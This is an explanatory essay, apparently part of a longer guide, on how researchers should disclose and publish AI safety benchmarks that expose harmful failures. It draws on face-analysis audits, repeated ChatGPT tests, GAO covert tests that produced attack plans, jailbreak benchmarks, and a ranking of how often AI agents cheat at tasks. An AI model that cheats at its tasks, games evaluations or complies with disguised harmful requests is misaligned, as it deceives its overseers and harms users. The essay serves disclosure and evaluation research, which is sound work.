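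Two other statements are more useful models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, says it could damage the companies' reputations and that its team quoted the policies directly to reduce that risk. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) lists what its team withheld, including private targets and exploit instructions, and admits that this limits how far others can repeat the tests. Both statements let readers scrutinize the decision to publish, though neither proves it was right.

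To claim that the gain to one side outweighs the gain to the other, a team needs evidence about both attackers and defenders. Commey proposes that reviewers estimate how soon each group would obtain an equivalent without the release and how much the release would add. They should also count the people whom public access would newly enable.

A team planning to release a blind-spot benchmark could ask volunteers to spend an hour looking for harms that a service misses, and show the draft paper to only half of them. A large difference between the groups would indicate that the paper gives unskilled readers substantial help. If most of the volunteers who hadn't seen the draft found the weakness anyway, that would give some support to the claim that attackers could already know about it. The benefits of publishing are harder to measure in advance, but the team can estimate how many users encounter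 the failure and ask developers how they would fix it. After publication, the team can retest the systems and ask moderators whether they see messages that imitate the published items. It can't observe what would have happened if it hadn't published, so some of the comparison will remain a judgement.

### The coercive-control example in numbers

A rough calculation with invented figures can show which judgement matters most. The services the team tested together miss 10,000 controlling threads a month. The developers would repair them after 18 months without publication, or after 6 months with it. The repaired services catch 40% of the threads they used to miss.

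Publication also teaches some abusers what the system misses. If none of them had already known, they would send 10% more controlling threads. Half already know, so the increase is 10% × 0.5 = 5%, or 500 extra threads a month until the blind spot is fixed.

Threads caught because of the earlier repair: 10,000 × 0.40 × 12 = 48,000

Extra threads before the repair: 10,000 × 0.05 × 6 = 3,000

The benefit of publishing exceeds the harm by 45,000 threads. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value at which the two would be equal.

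| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner publication brings the repair | 12 months | 2 months |
| Share of missed threads that repaired services catch | 40% | 2.5% |
| Increase in controlling threads before the repair | 5% | 80% |
| Harm of an extra thread compared with an existing one | Equal | 16 times as great |

The result doesn't depend much on the amount of uplift. Even if no abuser had known about the weakness, the increase would be 10%, far below the 80% needed to reverse the result. A slow repair could more plausibly reverse it. If publication brought the repair forward by only one month, the services would catch 4,000 more threads, but abusers would send 8,500 extra threads during the 17 months before the repair. If the developers ignored the paper and kept to their original schedule, publication would add 9,000 threads and prevent none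 through earlier repair.

Customers could reduce that loss by changing services, but only if they know which service performs better. To offset 500 extra threads a month, they would have to move about an eighth of the missed threads to a service that already catches 40% of them.

The calculation also assumes that the extra threads stop once the services improve. If they continued indefinitely and the repaired services missed 60% of them, publishing would still have the better total for about 13 years. So a team in this position would learn more by finding out how quickly developers respond to published failures than by refining its estimate of how many abusers read research papers.

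## Do companies fix what a public benchmark exposes?

Companies sometimes fix a failure after researchers publish it, but hardly anyone has measured how often. In the best-documented case, all three companies named in a 2018 study of face-analysis software had released more accurate versions by August of that year. The evidence on chatbots is newer and weaker, and in one repeated test the newer model did slightly worse than the older one.

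### What *Gender Shades* found

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three services, sold in 2017 by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese provider Face++, that guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. None of the companies reported in its documentation how well its service did on existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks would have hidden errors on darker-skinned people anyway, because 80% and 86% of the people in the two that the researchers examined had lighter skin.

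The researchers therefore built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the upper three types darker and the lower three lighter. Most portraits show a person facing the camera with a neutral expression or a smile, so the test was easier than many real uses.

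The services classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but their errors fell mostly on one group:

| Error rate, 2017 | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

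Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have caused some of these errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. Among the South African members, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

### What changed by the following year

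In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested | 31.4% |

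All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. Overall error fell by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. The coercive-control calculation uses a repair time of six months after publication, which is realistic if developers respond as quickly as these companies did.

Microsoft's mistakes on the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test set fell from about 56 to about 4, far too large a drop to be chance. IBM's service still misclassified one in six of these women. Amazon and Kairos had the highest overall error rates of the five, at 8.7% and 6.6%, but made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

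The companies did not explain exactly how they fixed their systems. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed training data, which suggests that more varied photographs helped. IBM built Diversity in Faces, its dataset of Flickr photographs, in response to the audit.

### Did publication cause the repairs?

There are good reasons to think *Gender Shades* contributed to the improvements at IBM and Microsoft. Both companies referred to the study when they announced their updates, and the largest improvements were for the group it had singled out. Amazon and Kairos still had the same weakness in 2018, so general progress in the industry had not removed it.

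However, nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's service in 2017, so nobody knows how much either had improved by 2018. If Amazon's service had misclassified half of the darker-skinned women in 2017, its error rate for them would have fallen by about 19 percentage points without the company being named, roughly as much as Microsoft's did.

The two groups of companies also differed in other ways. The researchers chose the original three partly for their market share, and added Amazon after learning that police used its software. They added Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so it knew about the problem and may already have been working on it. That would make the effect of publication look smaller than it was. IBM may have been preparing its new version before the study appeared, since 66 days is a short time to retrain and release a product. The researchers had also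 warned the original three companies before publication, and the retest cannot separate the effect of that warning from that of bad publicity.

Publication probably sped up the repairs, but the retest cannot show by how much. Researchers planning a similar study could measure the effect better by testing every company at the start, including those they do not intend to name.

### Companies may repair only what was tested

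Raji and colleagues ran the celebrity test in *Saving Face* in October 2019. Researchers had already published gender classification results for Microsoft and Amazon, but not for Clarifai, the third company tested. The accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai.

The researchers also asked each service to estimate age, and counted an answer as correct if it was within eight years. The gap for age was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that somebody has publicly tested.

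The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The study measured each service once, so the age gaps may have been even larger before. Estimating age is also harder than classifying gender. The darker-skinned women were older on average than the lighter-skinned women (37 versus 32), which could account for part of the gap. Nobody had audited Clarifai, yet its age gap was smaller, at 11 points, although it was right only 55% of the time.

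A company that has fixed gender classification may still sell software that fails at a different task, such as telling one Black woman from another. Raji and Buolamwini cite a later NIST study of 189 facial recognition algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm.

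Improving a system's accuracy doesn't always address the main objection to it. Software that sorts everyone into men and women excludes non-binary people and can harm transgender people even when its error rate is low, so Raji and colleagues question whether improving it was the best use of the companies' effort.

A company can also withdraw or restrict a product instead of repairing it. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. These steps stop some developers from using a flawed product, but they make it harder to test while large customers may still be using it.

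*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned or that their owners had already given up. Owners had abandoned 24, including Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating disorders charity. Some owners ignored their critics or tried to discredit them. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the share abandoned does not show how often such campaigns succeed.

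### How to tell a repair from tuning to the test

A real repair reduces failures across the whole class of harm, while tuning to the benchmark reduces them only on the published items or very similar ones.

The 2018 retest used the same faces as the first test, so it could not fully establish whether the companies had improved their systems in general or only on those faces. According to Raji and Buolamwini, nobody had shared the test set with the public or the companies by then, although a footnote in *Gender Shades* offered it for download. Even without the download, a company could have rebuilt the set from the details in the paper and the portraits on government websites.

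IBM built its own version of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the independent retest found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, which removed many of the difficult faces. A company's retest therefore needs to count answers the same way as the original benchmark.

*Saving Face* offers some evidence that Microsoft's repair was real, because Microsoft's service classified gender correctly in 99.9% of a different set of photographs. But those photographs came from a public collection, so Microsoft could have trained on them.

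A better design uses fresh, unpublished items of the same kind. The team studying coercive control could write 400 controlling threads, divide them at random into two halves and test a moderation service on both. It would publish one half and keep the other. Six months later, it would repeat both tests and include harmless threads, because a service can catch more control simply by flagging more of everything. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

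| | Before publication | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Published controlling threads missed | 60% | 15% |
| Unpublished controlling threads missed | 60% | 45% |
| Unpublished harmless threads flagged | 10% | 12% |

The service improved by 45 points on the published threads but only 15 on the others, so two-thirds of the apparent gain came from tuning to the published threads. With 200 threads in each half, the 30-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. The team could report a real repair if the service had missed 15% of both halves, but if it had also begun to flag 40% of the harmless threads, the repair would have made the service worse for ordinary couples.

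The company may keep a record of the unpublished half, because the team has to send it to the company's service for the first test. To guard against this, the team can ask different writers to produce a third set just before the retest, following the same instructions. Independent readers should check that the new threads are about as hard to recognise as the old ones, because an easier set could make the system appear to have improved.

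The team should also run every set on some services that it did not name. If those services improve as much on unpublished threads as the named services do, general progress is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the benchmark.

### Repeated tests of chatbots

There is little systematic evidence on chatbots and moderation services, because most public tests measure a product only once. No retest comparable to the one in *Actionable Auditing* appears to exist for the five moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues examined.

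The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, has tested ChatGPT several times. In *Fake Friend* (2025), it describes its work as research, public campaigns and policy advocacy. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), its chief executive presented its results to New York City Council in October 2026, and the organisation asked supporters for donations in its account of the hearing. Its campaigning and fundraising give it a reason to emphasise failures, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to play them down.

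For its first test, in August 2025, the Center wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs for three imaginary teenagers. It sent each prompt 20 times through the API. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of the 1,200 responses were harmful. Journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for AP News' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025). They found that the chatbot typically gave a warning and then supplied detailed plans anyway.

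OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month and said that it was safer. The Center then tested GPT-5 and the earlier GPT-4o on the same 120 prompts, and GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses to GPT-4o's 52, as Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*. Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU platform for children's online safety, gives the rates as 53% for GPT-5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The Center had first reported a rate of 53% for GPT-4o, but that figure came from a larger test, so the two GPT-4o figures do not contradict each other.

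MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the Center blamed GPT-5's "safe-completion" approach, in which the model tries to give a safe answer instead of refusing. That explanation is plausible, but the models differed in many other ways. The difference in their results is also less certain than the headlines suggested. If the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from GPT-5 being about 3 points better to 22 points worse. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI had not solved the problem, but only weakly supports the claim that GPT-5 was a step backward.

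Reporting individual failures did not bring much response either. The Center submitted 20 harmful responses through OpenAI's reporting form for EU users and received no reply to 19 of them (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*). A company can repair a failure without replying to the person who reported it, but that person then has no way of knowing it was repaired.

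In November 2026, the Center published another test, in which 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful. The figure rose to 82% when testers used simple workarounds, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The drop from 53% to 41% does not show whether ChatGPT became safer, because the new test examined different promises, including parental notifications and limits on emotional dependence.

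People can also keep citing results after the products they describe are gone. The Center and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025 and found that eight helped with planning violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The Center was still citing that figure to the city council ten months later.

The most useful before-and-after test of a chatbot is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, and is partly funded by companies whose products it reviews. It tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, then sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched new protections for teenagers on 18 August.

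ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some got worse. After the launch, it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. This is strong evidence that announcing a protection does not ensure that it works. The results do not show whether earlier public tests led OpenAI to introduce the protections. The company had added parental controls in September 2025, a month after *Fake Friend*, but the timing alone does not prove that the report prompted them.

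*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the results in detail. The company said its own larger-scale data showed hotline information appearing more often to users under 18 during the test period. That could be true even if ChatGPT missed a quarter of the teenagers who needed help, because a count of hotline messages leaves out the conversations that should have had one but didn't.

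The two sides also disagree about parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The Institute thinks alerts depend on weeks of account history, because only its older accounts triggered them. OpenAI replied that much of the testing happened before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Testers could test these explanations by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations, which should trigger alerts if OpenAI is right.

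## Who should be told first, and should failing systems be named?

Researchers should normally tell the developers of the failing systems first, and tell them all on the same day. Disputes like the one over OpenAI's parental alerts are easier to settle before publication, while researchers can still repeat a test or correct a mistake. Whether to name the systems in public is harder to decide because it depends on how reliable the comparison is and who could use it.

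### How coordinated disclosure works for software

A security researcher who finds a flaw sends the developer a private report with the steps to reproduce it. The developer confirms the flaw, writes a fix and agrees on a publication date with the researcher. On that date, the developer releases the update and the researcher publishes the details, so users learn about the flaw when they can install the fix.

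The researcher normally sets a deadline so that the developer cannot delay the repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if they have not fixed it. When many products share a flawed component, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact the affected companies in confidence.

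### Why the custom fits AI badly

The same flaw often affects several developers' systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that researchers may report a flaw to only one developer and overlook others whose systems share it. But telling more organisations makes a leak more likely. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of leaking the finding before publication. The chance of a leak is then about 10% with five organisations (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% with 20.

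A blind spot may also be impossible to repair completely. The disclosure timetable for a software flaw ends with a patch, but a moderation service might still miss many controlling messages after months of work, and nobody has defined how much improvement counts as a repair. Researchers should therefore set a publication date instead of promising to wait until the problem is solved. Meanwhile, they can ask the developer to warn its customers about what the service does not detect.

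If an open-weight model has a blind spot, the companies that host it or build apps on it need notice too, not just the developer, because they can add a separate guardrail. These companies are hard to find because, as Longpre and Appel note, companies often build AI models into products without telling the public. Neither notices nor fixes can reach private copies, so a long wait before publication protects fewer people than it would with a hosted chatbot.

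### Standard reports, legal protection and a shared coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to how researchers report AI flaws and how developers receive those reports.

Under one proposal, researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the company policies that the system's behaviour violates. If the flaw is in what the system writes, the report would also include how often bad outputs occurred. That frequency matters for a blind-spot benchmark because a developer can dismiss one bad reply as an accident, but not 120 bad replies to 200 prompts.

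Longpre and Appel also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw. They found that many companies offered only an email address, and that "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, often covered only security flaws. Someone who found that a chatbot writes apology letters for women whose partners control them might have had nowhere suitable to report it. Longpre and Appel recommend a reporting system that lets researchers stay anonymous and discuss the fix with the company.

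These programmes would include a legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its testing rules. This would remove a deterrent, but a company can waive only its own claims. It cannot exempt anyone from criminal law, so a safe harbour would not let researchers test whether an image generator produces child sexual abuse material.

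The third proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it their reports, and it would pass them to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. This would spare a small research team from finding and negotiating with 20 companies. But the centre would hold many reports of unrepaired flaws, which would make it a target for theft, and companies might press it for repeated extensions. It would need to limit extensions and have funding that does not depend on the companies asking for them.

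Developers have adopted some of these ideas. In 2024, for example, Anthropic began a bounty that paid invited researchers for finding ways around its safeguards, but the program focused on subjects such as weapons and hacking. A reporting channel also does little if nobody answers, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate found with OpenAI's form.

Terms of service remain an obstacle. Longpre and Appel point out that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter researchers if companies interpret them broadly. A script that sends thousands of test items and saves the answers could count as automatic data collection. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues left closed models out of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, partly because the providers' terms might prohibit adversarial testing. A doctoral student has even more reason to avoid these systems than a large consortium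 with company members.

### The arguments over naming

Naming a failing system lets its customers act on the result. A dating site cannot question its supplier about a failure that a paper attributes to "Service C". Naming also puts public pressure on developers, which probably sped up the repairs after the face-analysis audits.

Naming can also reward openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies by name, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency. However, the index mainly grades policies and practices, and a company with good policies can still sell a chatbot with a blind spot.

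The main argument against naming failing systems is that attackers learn which one to choose. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing less detail about each system. Maple and colleagues give each named model an overall grade, but combine all the models when reporting results for each type of harm. Readers can see which model is weakest overall, but not which one to use for a particular crime.

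Naming can also penalize developers whose systems are easy to test. All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark are open-weight, so their developers received public grades while the makers of closed chatbots received none. A reader might wrongly conclude that the closed chatbots are safer. Researchers should list the systems they wanted to test but could not, and explain why. They should also choose systems by a published rule, which makes it harder to single out an easy target. Maple and colleagues, for example, ranked eligible models by their downloads in the previous month.

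A mistaken claim can cost a company customers and lead buyers to a worse product. Rankings are especially prone to such mistakes. Suppose five services each miss half of all controlling threads, and a team tests them on 200 threads. If their mistakes are independent, the best and worst scores will differ by about 8 percentage points on average, by chance. A table would rank the services from first to fifth even though they are equally good.

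A flaw in a benchmark's design can also put one system at a disadvantage. After testing, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight models they tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had helped to generate some of the disguised prompts. They had also used it when choosing how to produce the prompts, so its result may look worse than it should. They disclosed the problem and kept the model in the results. They also calculated that leaving out the prompts it had helped to generate would not change its grade.

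They have also accepted a member organisation's suggestion to give a margin of error with any result for a named model on a particular type of harm. They withheld those results because they could not yet calculate a margin that included their AI judge's mistakes. Other teams should follow this rule, since a company has a fair complaint if a paper names its product without showing how uncertain the figure is.

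Developers also need a way to challenge a result. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, developers can email the organisation questions about an official score, but they are not shown the items their system failed, because those could end up in training data. Without the items, a developer cannot identify a wrong verdict. An independent expert could review disputed verdicts without giving the items to the developer.

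### How MLCommons and the GAO reported their results

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took a different approach from MLCommons. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) named the four chatbots tested but reported each one's results under a letter from A to D.

| | MLCommons | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems tested** | Eight open-weight models | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok |
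| **Warning before publication** | 14 days | At least 33 days |
| **Results tied to a name** | Overall grade and loss of safety when requests are disguised | Only that all four chatbots failed |
| **Results not tied to a name** | Results by type of harm | Which chatbot failed in which scenario |
| **Developers' say** | Could decline publication only if the licence or terms prohibited benchmarking | Could comment in the report |

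When MLCommons announced its benchmarking policy, it said that its 14-day notice tells developers it will include their systems, and that it had to balance this notice against keeping the results up to date. The notice period is not meant for repairs. Two weeks is enough time for a developer to point out that a team tested the wrong version, but rarely enough to retrain a model. IBM, the fastest company in the face-analysis audit, took 66 days to release a new version.

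The policy lets the provider of an open-weight model decline publication only if the licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking. No developer in the October release could use this exception. Under this rule, a company can't withdraw just because it scored badly, but a developer that expects bad results could prohibit benchmarking in its next licence. MLCommons could discourage this by naming every system it leaves out for that reason.

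The GAO tested the chatbots in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Secrecy during testing has a clear advantage, because a developer that knows its hosted chatbot is being tested could watch for the testers' accounts or adjust the system. This is less of a problem with an open-weight model, since researchers can download a fixed copy before they contact anyone. In either case, researchers can test first and still notify the developer before publication.

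ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO staff later interviewed officials from all four companies and gave the findings to those that asked for them. GAO's report contains comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. GAO dated it 16 October and released it on 18 November, so the companies knew about the tests at least 33 days before the public did.

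All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. They also pointed to their existing policies and noted that models make mistakes or that no technology can prevent every misuse. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. Brinsa replies that almost every answer can pass when a company grades them one at a time, even though the whole conversation gives a user something dangerous. Printing the companies' comments lets readers see this disagreement, but checking the claimed improvements would require a new test.

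The GAO left out its prompts, the detailed instructions the chatbots produced, and the key matching each letter to a company. It published redacted or re-created versions of some other material. According to ABC News, it did this to prevent misuse.

Using letters instead of names for the chatbots also prevents an unfair comparison. The GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid, and it tested each chatbot only once. A chatbot that failed in one scenario might have done better in the other. The tests prove that each system can fail but don't measure how often, and a table with names would have encouraged readers to rank them anyway.

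Even with the letters, readers could tell that each company's product had failed, because all four had. If only one had failed, the same format would have been unfair to the other three, since readers would have suspected all four equally. In that case the researchers should either name the failing system or keep the whole list of systems confidential.

Replacing service names with letters also fails to hide their identities if a team publishes its test items, because anyone can run the items on each service and see which one matches Service C. The companies' comments can identify them too, for example if one company mentions how many prompts it received and the report gives that number for each letter. Anonymous results therefore suit a public body that wants to show that a danger exists and intends to keep its test private, but they are a poor choice for a benchmark that customers should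 be able to use.

### When the tester has something to gain

Some testers earn money from AI safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a public ranking of named models on 1 December. On one of its 17 benchmarks, which measures how often AI agents cheat at their tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Alarming results can bring customers to a firm that sells testing or protection, while a bad grade for an important client can cost it business. These incentives can affect results without anyone falsifying them, because the firm chooses the scenarios, and some will suit one company's models better than another's.

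Proposals for better disclosure can also involve conflicts of interest. Longpre's co-authors include people from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounty programmes for other companies and would gain business if AI developers started more of them. Readers should know about this interest, though it does not make the proposals wrong, and the firms' experience is useful.

Testers may also work for a competitor. The team behind the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which develop AI models. MLCommons answers that its directors and officers have a legal duty to the organisation, that it designs tests through an open process, that several outside suppliers write the prompts, and that companies have little long-term incentive to cheat. The open process and outside suppliers are real protections, but the legal duty is a weaker one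 because it doesn't necessarily bind the employees of other companies who help design a test. A company about to launch a product may care more about next month's grade than about the long term.

Maple and colleagues sent preliminary results to members of their working group before publication. This may have helped catch errors, but it could give a company with staff in the group more time to prepare than a rival outside it. All developers should receive their results on the same day.

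Benchmark organizations can also take money directly from the companies they test, as the Youth AI Safety Institute does for some of its funding. For the first version of AILuminate, MLCommons offered to include its sponsors' systems in the public results. Sponsorship doesn't buy a better grade, but a sponsor that expects a bad one can decline, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

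Researchers should disclose any payment, free computing credit, job or client relationship that connects them to a tested company or its competitors. They should do so beside the results, where a reader comparing products will see it. Disclosure alone does not remove bias, so someone without such ties should approve the items before testing and settle disputes afterwards.

### A disclosure timetable for the coercive-control example

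The team studying coercive control must decide how long to wait after telling the developers before telling the public. In the earlier calculation, which used invented figures, repaired services catch 4,000 more controlling threads a month, and publication leads abusers to send 500 extra threads a month until the repair. Suppose the repair takes developers six months once they start.

If they start when they receive the private report, each month the team waits before publishing prevents 500 extra threads. If they ignore the report and start only after publication, each month of waiting delays the repair by a month, and the services miss 4,000 threads that they would have caught. Waiting therefore reduces the total only if the chance that developers will act on a private report is above:

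4,000 / (4,000 + 500) ≈ 89%

Few teams could be that confident, so the timetable should be short unless the developers show that they are working on a repair. Waiting would be easier to justify for a failure that attackers could exploit more widely. If publication led to 4,000 extra threads a month instead of 500, waiting would make sense with any chance above 50%.

The team still needs a few weeks to correct mistakes and prepare advice for users. It chooses 45 days:

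| Day | Who hears | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | Two survivors' organisations | Describes the finding in confidence, without naming services, and asks how publication could put people at risk |
| 0 | Every developer whose service it tested | Sends each a standard flaw report on its own service, with 20 sample threads and the publication date |
| 14 | Developers that dispute a result | Asks an independent expert to review the disputed labels |
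| 30 | The same survivors' organisations | Shares the draft paper and the names of the services, so that helplines can prepare |
| 45 | The public | Publishes the paper, the developers' replies and safety advice written with the survivors' organisations |

The survivors' organisations hear first because publication could endanger the people they support, and because they may see dangers the researchers miss. For example, a helpline worker might warn that one sample thread would give abusers a new idea. The organisations cannot veto the paper, but if the team rejects their advice, it should tell them why before publication.

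The team extends the deadline once, to day 90, if by day 30 the developers whose systems account for most of the missed threads have given it an updated version to test. A promise to look into the problem is not enough. The team publishes early if someone else reveals the blind spot or if moderators see abusers exploiting it, since secrecy then no longer protects anyone.

The paper names every service, gives its miss rate and false alarm rate with margins of error, and groups services that the test cannot reliably tell apart. It leaves out which controlling tactics each service misses most often, but the developers receive that breakdown privately on day 0 because they need it for the repair.

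## Which parts of a benchmark should be public?

A research team can release each part of a benchmark separately. The team studying coercive control could publish its scoring rules, share its message threads with people who accept terms of use, and keep its most explicit material on a secured computer. Each part helps different readers, but it may also help a wrongdoer exploit a system's weakness or help a developer game the benchmark by raising a system's score without making the system safer.

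Maple and colleagues suggest that researchers judge the risk of misuse by asking whether the information only documents a weakness or greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

### What each part reveals

Definitions of the harm categories let readers see what a benchmark leaves out. In 2024, Vidgen and colleagues listed violent domestic abuse under violent crimes but excluded purely emotional or psychological harm, so readers could see that the category would not test for most coercive control. A developer could also use the definitions to make a chatbot refuse everything on the listed topics. Vidgen and colleagues discouraged this, and harmless test items on the same topics would expose it. Wrongdoers gain little from a broad category such as domestic abuse. But in a blind-spot benchmark, the category itself may be the discovery, so the team has to decide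 whether to publish at all before considering the other parts.

Publishing a benchmark's scoring rules lets readers see what the researchers count as a failure, which matters most when reasonable people disagree about what should count. The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to people who are exploring violent extremism or airing grievances. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation said in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that a chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. The foundation did not require unanimity because people disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. If it published the votes as well as the rule, readers could see which failures were close.

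Developers can exploit a badly designed scoring rule. If researchers count refusal phrases, a developer can train a chatbot to apologise and then answer anyway. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical requests, avoids this by grading a reply on the information it contains, even if it begins with a refusal. A rule like this is safe to publish because the easiest way to satisfy it is to withhold the information.

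Code that runs a test and calculates the scores helps others find mistakes, and wrongdoers can do little with it. Vidgen and colleagues released their code for this under an open licence. Code that produces new test prompts is riskier if the prompts are designed to get past guardrails, because wrongdoers could use it to produce more. Maple and colleagues withhold this kind of code.

Publishing an AI judge's settings, such as its models, prompts and threshold for calling a reply a failure, lets outsiders run the same judge and look for errors. But it also lets a developer train a chatbot until the judge passes its replies, including harmful ones. Maple and colleagues publish their judge's scoring rules and measured error rates, but withhold its models, prompts, thresholds and method of combining verdicts. This lets readers see how often the judge errs without giving developers a copy to train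 against.

Zhu and colleagues plan to release the code of their automated grader, which looks for signs such as quantities and ordered steps. They found that it sometimes misses useful information written without conventional numbers. A developer who tuned a chatbot to this grader might improve its score without making its replies much less useful to a wrongdoer.

Publishing a benchmark's test items lets outsiders check the labels, repeat the test and repair their own systems. But published items can also end up in training data, and wrongdoers can copy them. The harm from copying depends on the item. Wrongdoers could write a one-line request for harmful help themselves, but a published prompt that reliably gets past a guardrail saves them from having to develop one.

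A chatbot's responses are usually the most dangerous part of a dataset. A moderation service's verdicts are harmless on their own, but a reader who also has the threads and the service's name can identify messages that the service lets through. Researchers therefore need to consider which parts a reader could combine, as well as the risk of each part alone.

Overall scores help customers compare products. Scores for each type of harm are often more useful, because a bank and a children's charity worry about different failures. But a wrongdoer can also use these detailed scores to choose a product for a particular purpose. The detailed scores are also less precise, because each one is based on fewer test items.

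### How MLCommons moved away from open prompts

In 2024, MLCommons released every prompt in version 0.5 of its benchmark, along with the labelling guidelines and harm categories. The CC BY licence lets anyone reuse the material if they give credit. Vidgen and colleagues expected later versions to be less open. They considered withholding a random share of the prompts or certain kinds of prompt, delaying publication by perhaps six months, and retiring the dataset if it became unreliable. They recognised that people may trust a hidden test less and learn less from it.

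For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons kept the official prompts private and published only the practice set. Together, the two sets contain more than 24,000 prompts for each supported language. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and repair weaknesses, and the official set then tests the repair on prompts the developers have not seen. The two sets need to be equally difficult. Otherwise, a worse official result might only mean that the official prompts were harder.

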